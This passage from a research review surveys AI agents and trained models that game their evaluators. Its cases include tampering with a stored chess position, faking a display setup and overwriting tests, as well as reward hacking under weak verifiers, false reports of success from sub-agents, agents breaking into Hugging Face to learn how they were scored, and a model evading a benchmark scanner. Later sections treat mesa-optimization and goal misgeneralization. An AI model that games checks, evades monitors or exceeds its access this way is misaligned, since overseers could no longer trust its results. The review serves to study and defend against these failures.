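|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
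| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The weaker model wrote only 101 programs, but at the stronger model's rate of 7.8 per cent, one would still expect about eight exploits among them. But the comparison involves only two models and one task, and the percentages depend on the inspector's judgement.

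The model's access to files and code execution probably matters too. Vesper's agents worked in a folder that also contained the evaluation code. Without the inspector, GPT-5.2-Codex produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The same model wrote about 1,500 programs in OpenEvolve, where it could not open files or run anything, and none scored above 2.55.

A score of 10 billion is impossible. The circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most 1, the area of the square. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size, so it cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues used a similar limit to find the best valid program in runs without the inspector, discarding scores above 3.

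This program scored 2.63599, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 and the best human result of 2.6340. When the agents could not consult past results, the runs with the inspector reached the same score. When they could, the inspected runs did slightly worse, at 2.63110. These scores do not show an improvement from inspection, although Ishibashi and colleagues argue that it improves the search. Inspection used tokens, so the runs with it produced about a quarter fewer programs. Unlike a numerical limit, inspection might also catch an exploit with a believable score, such as 2.7.

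### Performance on separate tests

Evolved programs can also overfit the tests used in the search, as GenProg's patches did. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four evolutionary systems. Some tasks were programming-competition problems with public tests, which the search can use, and private tests, which decide the final ranking. They compared results on the public and private tests in 30 cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems.

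On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests. These improvements raised OpenEvolve's rating on the private tests by 1,606 points, but ShinkaEvolve's private rating fell by 1,610. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the systems rather than chance.

The amount of feedback can affect overfitting. Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for running jobs on spot instances, which are cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. When the language model received only the average cost, the evolved rules reduced costs by 7.7 per cent. Showing it the five worst cases raised the saving to 13.0 per cent, but showing it full details of every case brought the saving down to 10.2 per cent. In their main experiment, the search used 30 per cent of the recorded cases. On the full set, its best rule met every deadline and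 saved 6 per cent more on average than the best published method.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. This one detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design and tried about 2,500 others. They estimate that it closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

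| Test | Starting design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Newly written jailbreaks missed | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |

The overall error fell on test data that the search had not used, so by this measure the search component served the system's objective. But the score left out jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past safeguards, and long harmless prompts. The evolved probe missed more of the known jailbreaks than the starting design did and raised more false alarms on the long prompts. The researchers' own best designs performed about as well overall as the evolved one.

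The test results improved less than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the early progress to luck, because the same design performs differently each time it is trained. To reduce this form of the optimizer's curse, they trained each design several times.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks for testing the probes, and the search found an exploit. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the server. The team changed the score to count a missing response as a failure, and they mention that Georgiev and colleagues had encountered a similar problem. Kramár's team now begins with a short run, compares the score with measures that the search does not optimise, and fixes whatever explains the difference before starting a longer run.

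## Language-model agents working inside scaffolds

The language models in the previous section wrote programs, while a separate loop scored them and chose which to keep. A language-model agent does much of the loop's work itself. A program around the model, called a scaffold, gives it instructions, memory and tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model takes an action, reads the result and decides what to try next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A verifier, which may be a script or another language model, then scores the outcome.

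Unlike GenProg, which had only its tests, an agent can read the user's request, so it has information about the intended objective as well as the score. Because an agent acts over many steps, an early action can change files that the verifier reads later. Developers have usually also trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they score well on some other evaluator, so the agent may bring habits that the designers of its current host system never asked for.

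### Changing the game instead of winning it

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told agents to win a chess game against a powerful engine. Each agent could run commands on the computer that stored the game. KataGo's search can only examine legal moves, but these agents could also alter the stored board position.

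OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37 per cent of runs and won that way in 6 per cent. DeepSeek R1 also tried without a hint, though less often. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after being told in the prompt that normal play would not work. In a later version of the paper, o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, often interfered by default.

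The difference between the two groups might come from their training, but reasoning models are also better at finding exploits, and the experiment cannot separate this ability from a greater inclination to use them. The wording of the instruction also matters, because the models were told to win, and in one run o1-preview wrote that this did not necessarily mean winning fairly. The models also had almost no chance of beating the engine legally, so the rates describe what agents do when an exploit is the only way to succeed.

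### How many tasks contain an exploit

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,860 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each task's verifier without doing the task. The models could not see the verifier's code.

The agents passed the verifier in 4,848 runs. A language model judged that 75 per cent of these runs used an exploit and the rest solved the task properly. The agents exploited 409 tasks, or 22 per cent of the total. These included 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge. The true number could be higher, since three models may have missed some exploits.

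One task was to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The agents found three separate ways to fake it:

- They built empty software packages with the names of the required ones.
- They started a dummy process with the name of the real display program.
- They replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

In another task, agents had to write a program to diagnose failing disks. One agent's program ignored the diagnostic data and based its report on file names such as "failing_hdd". Like many of GenProg's tests, these verifiers checked for signs that the work was done, and an agent could produce those signs without doing the work.

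Because Zeng and colleagues asked for exploits, their figures measure the opportunity for them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, comes closer to measuring models' inclination to use them. They altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. As in the chess experiment, no legitimate solution could succeed, so any pass revealed an exploit. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks. The rate depended on the prompt and on how much access the agent had to the tests.

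Rates are lower in another benchmark of tool-using agents. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that agents exploited the benchmark's grading scripts in 0 to 22.3 per cent of cases, depending on which of 13 leading models they used. Gupta and Joshi do not state whether the benchmark's instructions encouraged exploits, but the range suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal even when the tasks and verifiers are the same.

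### Moving the verifier out of reach

Many of these exploits work because the agent and the verifier share a computer. Zeng and colleagues developed a way to separate them and then repair the remaining faults automatically:

1. Run the verifier in its own sandbox, an isolated environment, and copy in only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
2. Give one language model, the hacker, the verifier's code and ask it to pass without doing the task.
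3. Give another, the fixer, the successful exploit. The fixer changes the verifier or narrows the list of copied files.
4. Accept the change only if a reviewing model approves it, known correct solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.
5. Attack the repaired version, and continue for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and the results were then tested with stronger models. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 5.

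| What the agent was asked to do | Original task | Separate verifier | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Find an exploit | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Find an exploit, given examples of known ones | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Find an exploit, given the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

By itself, running the verifier on a separate computer more than halved the success of attackers without extra information. It hardly affected attackers who could read the verifier's code, because they could still submit files that it would wrongly accept. A verifier that seems secure against one agent may therefore fail against another that knows more about it.

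A task from the Python library Astropy shows why one repair is rarely enough. At first, the separate verifier received the agent's whole working folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. After the fixer blocked this, the hacker submitted code that disabled the function the tests used to compare answers. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Some of the evolved programs in the previous section interfered with their evaluators in a similar way.

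When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, its success rate at exploiting the verifier was at least 72.5 per cent after a single repair based on up to 15 exploits, compared with 63.1 per cent after the repeated repairs. The safeguards in step 4 were also necessary. Without them, the final verifiers were slightly harder to exploit, but Opus 5's success rate on the real tasks fell to 71.2 per cent because the verifiers had begun to reject correct work.

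A strong agent with the verifier's code could still easily exploit the fully repaired tasks. On KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, separation reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of successful exploits from 85.5 per cent to zero when it lacked the code. With the code, Sol still exploited the tasks in 62.9 per cent of attempts after all the repairs.

### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

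In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

The distinction matters because the host had not given these agents the information they were looking for. The search components in the earlier cases found exploits only by producing candidates and seeing which scored well. An agent that knows a hidden evaluator exists can look for it directly. The results from Zeng and colleagues show how valuable such information is to an agent seeking an exploit, though an agent trying to do a task properly may also want to know the grading criteria. The motive is METR's interpretation of the agents' behaviour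 and reasoning, but it is clear that a test on isolated computers led to a break-in at an outside company, which was not part of the test's intended objective.

### What training against imperfect verifiers teaches

A model may already tend to exploit evaluators before it is placed in a scaffold, because earlier training rewarded it for this. Developers now train most reasoning models with verifiable rewards, where a program or another model checks each answer and training makes accepted answers more likely.

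Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one study they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of mathematics questions. The model's accuracy still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. In another, a verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate verifier. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

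This resembles the difference between the noisy evaluator and the rare exploit in the first section. Training makes the exploit more dangerous, however, because a model that has found it once can learn to repeat it, which raises the chance of an exploit in each new answer. In best-of-n, that chance stays the same.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process mathematically. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then:

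correct = p(1 − q)

Suppose the verifier accepts 60 per cent of answers at first, and half of those are wrong, so 30 per cent of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 90 per cent but the wrong share of accepted answers rises to 80 per cent, only 18 per cent are correct. In general, the score rises while correctness falls whenever p increases and:

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

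Two effects can raise q. First, training reinforces accepted answers in proportion to how often the model already gives them, so exploits receive more of the reinforcement as they become more common. Second, the same network produces every answer, so a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of exploits even more. This second effect can also favour correct answers instead.

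Moya and colleagues then prove that developers cannot detect the problem from the training records alone. The records contain the questions, the answers and the verifier's decisions, and they would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Developers need other information about correctness, which in practice means an independent measure.

They tested this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent of all answers were correct. Correctness rose to 95.2 per cent when the researchers fully checked a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to steer the model away from exploits. The researchers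 had made hacking unusually easy by first training the model on examples that included the exploit, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common the problem is.

### The training verifier and a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a training verifier's judgments and those of better judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. The verifier, also a language model, decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics but took no part in the training.

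Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
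| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The share of false credits may have grown partly because the model had run out of genuine improvements that this verifier could recognise. Quality eventually declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. Larger models showed the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini, although each result comes from a single training run.

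A typical mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many false-credit errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

The strong verifier also could not correct flaws in the rubrics. When comparing answers from before and after training, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions if it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent if it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent concerned errors or unwanted content. Such a model would probably give long answers in any scaffold, whether or not the scaffold rewarded length.

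### How a tendency to exploit can spread

A model can also pick up exploits from another model's outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on worked examples from another model, only 1.2 per cent of which contained an exploit. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the examples also learned to exploit the verifier, but their real performance stopped improving and did not collapse. Removing the examples that contained exploits prevented models from inheriting the problem.

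A model that can overwrite its verifier may also return to an exploit after giving it up. In another study in the survey, a model tried to tamper with its verifier, failed and went back to ordinary solutions, but later succeeded. This happened most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce, as they were for the agents playing chess. One small model eventually exploited the verifier in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems.

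Training can also find more exploits than repeated sampling. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 32 simulated versions of real regulations, each without the amendments that later closed its loopholes. They rewarded a model for plans that led to good outcomes for the person following the rules. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes, while best-of-n with the same number of plans found 54 per cent. The prompt contained no instruction to look for loopholes, but it did include a growing list of those that earlier plans had used and the researchers had since closed, which was a considerable hint.

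These studies explain how an agent could learn to exploit evaluators, but they don't establish that the agents in the chess experiment or the OpenAI test learned it this way. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that most concerned mathematics. They found no training studies of verifiers for agents. A learned habit of exploiting verifiers also doesn't require mesa-optimization, in which the model has an internal goal of its own.

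In at least one reported case, an agent learned an exploit during training. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use simulated smartphone apps, with a language model judging the text of its messages. The agent learned to fill its final answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the judge into accepting them. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this. Froger and colleagues do not report how often the exploit occurred.

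### Delegation to sub-agents

A coordinating agent may divide a task among several sub-agents, each of which reports back when it finishes. The coordinator then faces a smaller version of the host's problem. If it relies on these reports, each sub-agent is evaluating its own work.

False reports of success could build up across subtasks. Suppose a sub-agent completes a subtask 60 per cent of the time, admits failure 30 per cent of the time and wrongly reports success 10 per cent of the time. The coordinator repeats each subtask until it receives a report of success. Like a program that passes its unit tests, an accepted result can still be wrong. It is correct with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. If the whole task has ten such subtasks with independent errors, the coordinator will eventually receive ten reports of success, but all ten results will be correct only about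 21 per cent of the time.

The measured evidence on false reports is thin. Gaia2 includes a relevant experiment on delegation, but it records only whether the whole task succeeded. In its delegated version, each smartphone app has its own agent, and the coordinator can use the app only by sending that agent messages. Froger and colleagues combined a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a stronger one, Claude 4 Sonnet:

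| Coordinator | App agents | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 8.5% |
| Claude | Llama | 16.2% |
| Llama | Claude | 18.3% |
| Claude | Claude | 29.3% |

Improving either role helped, and improving the app agents helped slightly more. The weak results with Llama's app agents could come from false reports, but also from ordinary mistakes or accurately reported failures.

Delegation seems to lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed an average of 48.2 per cent of tasks across the five ordinary categories, but 17.9 per cent when it had to delegate. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose slightly, from 7.3 to 9.2 per cent. The delegated tasks came from a smaller selection, so the comparison is approximate. Longer exchanges of messages may also explain some of the drop, since parts of the benchmark have time limits.

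Checking a sub-agent's actions is safer than trusting its account of them. Gaia2's verifier checks every action that changes an app against a human-written solution, and uses a language model only for flexible details such as the wording of an email. It agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 test runs. A language model judging whole runs alone agreed on 72 per cent, and only 53 per cent of the runs it accepted were correct. A coordinator in ordinary use has no human-written solution, but it could still inspect the files or messages that a sub-agent produced.

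### Agents that improve a scaffold

An agent can also rewrite the scaffold that another model works in. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models do this. Each started with a minimal scaffold around a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and could revise the scaffold's code up to 20 times over 48 hours. After each revision, the revising model received the results on 160 tasks in web search, office work or general assistance. The final scaffold was then tested on 448 different tasks to provide an independent measure.

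The original scaffold scored 29.7 on the new tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 45.8, close to the 47.5 of scaffolds that people designed for each kind of task. Even the least successful model gained 6.2 points, so the search served the objective.

Most of the gain came from web search tasks, for which the original scaffold had no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5, while its score on office work rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. The score on one kind of task could also fall while the overall score rose. When Qwen3.7-Max improved a scaffold for a different model, GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score for general assistance fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

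Huang and colleagues give more detail on three of the lower-scoring models:

| Model revising the scaffold | Best score on visible tasks | Final score on visible tasks | Final score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 45.9 | 38.7 |

The final scaffolds scored between 3.5 and 7.2 points higher on the visible tasks than on the new ones. Some of this gap is probably overfitting, although the two sets may also differ slightly in difficulty. Two of the models also submitted a later scaffold instead of their best one. A better verifier would not have corrected these weaknesses in the search. Each model had only one run, and scores for identical scaffolds could differ by more than 2 points, so small differences between models mean little.

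The arrangement gave the agents many opportunities to cheat. To diagnose failures, they could read the correct answers to the visible tasks, and an agent might have copied those answers into the scaffold. Huang and colleagues therefore limited what the agents could write to and what the scaffold could read:

- The agent could change only the scaffold and a separate folder for its notes. The scoring code ran elsewhere.
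- The model inside the scaffold received each task without its answer, in a fresh workspace that contained none of the agent's notes.
- The agent never saw the new tasks or their results, and could not change the scaffold once the final test began.
- A scanner searched material from the web for known benchmark answers. If such material reached the model, that attempt scored zero.
- A language model read the complete record of each run to look for attempts to evade the scanner.

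The instructions also told the agents not to exploit the benchmark or conceal what they did. In the run with MiniMax M3, the final check still found attempts to get past the scanner. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero, which gave the model a corrected overall score of 41.4. The other eight models showed no such behaviour. MiniMax M3's attempts are a clearer sign of inclination than exploits produced in an audit that asks for them, since the agent had legitimate ways to improve its score and explicit instructions against evasion. But the evidence comes from one run, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many attempts were affected or how reliably their check detects concealment.

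## Planning learned inside a neural network that plays Sokoban

In the earlier cases, people chose the search component and gave it a score to maximise. Training can also produce a search component that no one designed, as it did in a neural network that learned to plan its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. The network's designers chose the reward for training, but not how the planner would compare plans, so researchers have had to look inside the network to find the score the planner uses.

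### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer. The training objective is called the base objective, and the network's own search objective is called the mesa-objective.

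Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "behavioral objective", for the goal a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour.

They use a simple model to explain why training might produce a search at all. Suppose training can do a total amount P of optimisation, spread over N kinds of puzzle that need completely different solutions. It can also build a planner that does an amount x of optimisation on each puzzle it meets, at a one-off cost of f(x). Each puzzle then receives:

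(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and a planner with x = 10 uses 500, then 10 puzzles are worse off with the planner, because each receives 60 units instead of 100. With 1,000 puzzles, each receives 10.5 units with the planner and only 1 without it. Search is therefore more useful when tasks vary. Memory also makes search more useful, because it lets a network continue a long calculation from one step to the next.

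Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why the mesa-objective might differ from the reward:

- The training tasks may not distinguish between them. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward.
- A substitute goal can save computation. People care directly about food and pain, which is much easier than working out how each action affects the spread of their genes.
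- Many wrong objectives fit the training data, and some of them are probably simpler than the right one. Training tends to favour simple solutions.
- Training improves a network in small steps. A network can benefit from pursuing a substitute goal before it has learned how that goal relates to the reward.

They also describe planners that have the wrong objective but behave well because their search is limited or mistaken. Similarly, weak beam search kept translation programs from producing empty translations.

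### Sokoban and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box and make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on up to 900,000 Sokoban levels. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has a memory of 32 grids, called channels, whose squares correspond to those of the board. The network carries this memory from one move to the next.

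The training was model-free, meaning it made rewarded moves more likely without giving the network a model of the game or a search procedure. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels. A network with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84 per cent.

A nine-layer version trained on harder levels solved 80 per cent of the hardest set in under 48 minutes. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 per cent of that set but took 10 hours.

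### More levels solved with extra computation

If the network plans, extra time before the first move should help it. Guez and colleagues tested this by making the network wait at the start of each level, and its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent. A simpler network with memory but no grid structure did not improve from waiting.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and found a similar gain. Its success rate on medium levels rose from 76.6 per cent with no waiting to a peak of 81.3 per cent with six steps of waiting. With the extra time, the network solved 6.9 per cent of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2 per cent that it had previously solved. In the newly solved levels, it took longer to place the first three boxes and less time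 to place the last, apparently because it had stopped making quick pushes that blocked a later box.

The network also gains computing time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. It usually does this within the first five moves, even though every move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Making the network wait six steps first removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

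Under the first section's definition, the planner inherits the objective over this range, but here we can see only the independent measure, not the planner's own score.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a square's activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's route. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of the future route. A similar probe by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

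The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves, the plan matched its later behaviour more closely over the 15 extra ticks. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the plan changed the network's behavior. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then adjusted its activations to represent "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after these adjustments, compared with random adjustments of a similar size.

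| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network clearly acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual examples.

### How the network builds a plan

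Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning process through the network's weights. They found that 59 of its 96 channels directly represent planned movements. In one channel, for instance, a square is active if a box will move right from it. Erasing the information these 59 channels stored from earlier moves cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5 per cent, and erasing it in a random 37 of the 59 cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

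The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a square at a time. It prefers to continue in a straight line.
3. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value. This spreads back along the path and erases it, which lets another path grow.
4. If several directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the others and the most active one wins.
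5. Other channels pick out the player's next move from the completed plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they made the negative values at some walls positive, the network stopped backtracking and planned a path straight through the wall. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

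The researchers also used their account of how the network plans to improve it. Plans fade as they get longer, so the network could not solve zigzag levels wider than 15 squares. The researchers raised this limit to 25 squares by making the connections that maintain and extend plans 20 per cent stronger. Making them much stronger than that could leave the network stuck on a bad path.

The mechanism for choosing between directions appeared within 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total. Four other networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and connections.

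### The planner's objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and identify a difference between its objective and the reward. The network gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. A planner that optimized this reward would count a path's length against it, but the activations that determine which path the network chooses do not represent length.

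The network still usually chooses short paths because its search extends all paths at about the same speed. A shorter path therefore tends to connect a box to its target first, and it then suppresses the competing paths.

To separate the effect of a path's length from the effect of how soon it could be completed, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory at the start of a level. One path was 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one.

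This is a real but small difference between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Six extra pushes reduce the score by 0.6 points, while finishing the level adds 10, and the researchers had to alter the network's memory to expose the difference. The result also illustrates how a planner can behave well because its search is limited. If this planner could complete every path at once, nothing in its activations would lead it to choose the shorter ones.

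The penalty for each move still influences the network in other ways. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these replaced many of their circles with waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues also think the network's separate estimate of future reward probably reflects the plan's length by counting its active squares. The reward can therefore shape one part of a network without being part of the objective that its planner uses.

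The planner may not fit the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. In this network, the same activations serve as both the plan and the measure of how good it is, and no separate part adds up the value of each complete plan.

This is probably the most complete account so far of both a search process and its objective in one network. But it does not explain some of the network's choices, such as when it switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle can alter the plan. The Sokoban studies found no sign that the planner pursues any goal other than putting boxes on targets, but they did not test this with training levels in which another goal would have earned the same reward. The levels they used vary widely, which makes it less likely that another goal would have earned the same reward across them.

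### A wrong goal in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did run a test of that kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

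This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but in the training levels an agent could earn it either by trying to reach the coin or by moving right, just as an agent in the mazes with red doors could succeed by seeking either doors or red things.

Varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2 per cent of the levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered across the rightmost fifth of each level then collected coins anywhere.

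Langosco and colleagues inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its behaviour, so they identified a behavioural objective rather than a mesa-objective. Their result does not show that the agent searches for ways to reach the end, because a fixed habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would look much the same. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the altered levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent's result required little planning.

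This agent's policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, both of which worked during training. The policy had learned to move in a particular direction, while the value function had learned to favour a particular location, so it is too simple to describe the agent as having a single learned goal.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

Researchers have also found signs of planning in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, even when it chooses moves without the program's usual tree search.

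*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network represents future moves in difficult puzzles and uses them to choose its next move. That study followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it did not establish whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does compare alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

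The network does not always play the move that this look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right answer but the final output was wrong, and compared them with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in both groups.

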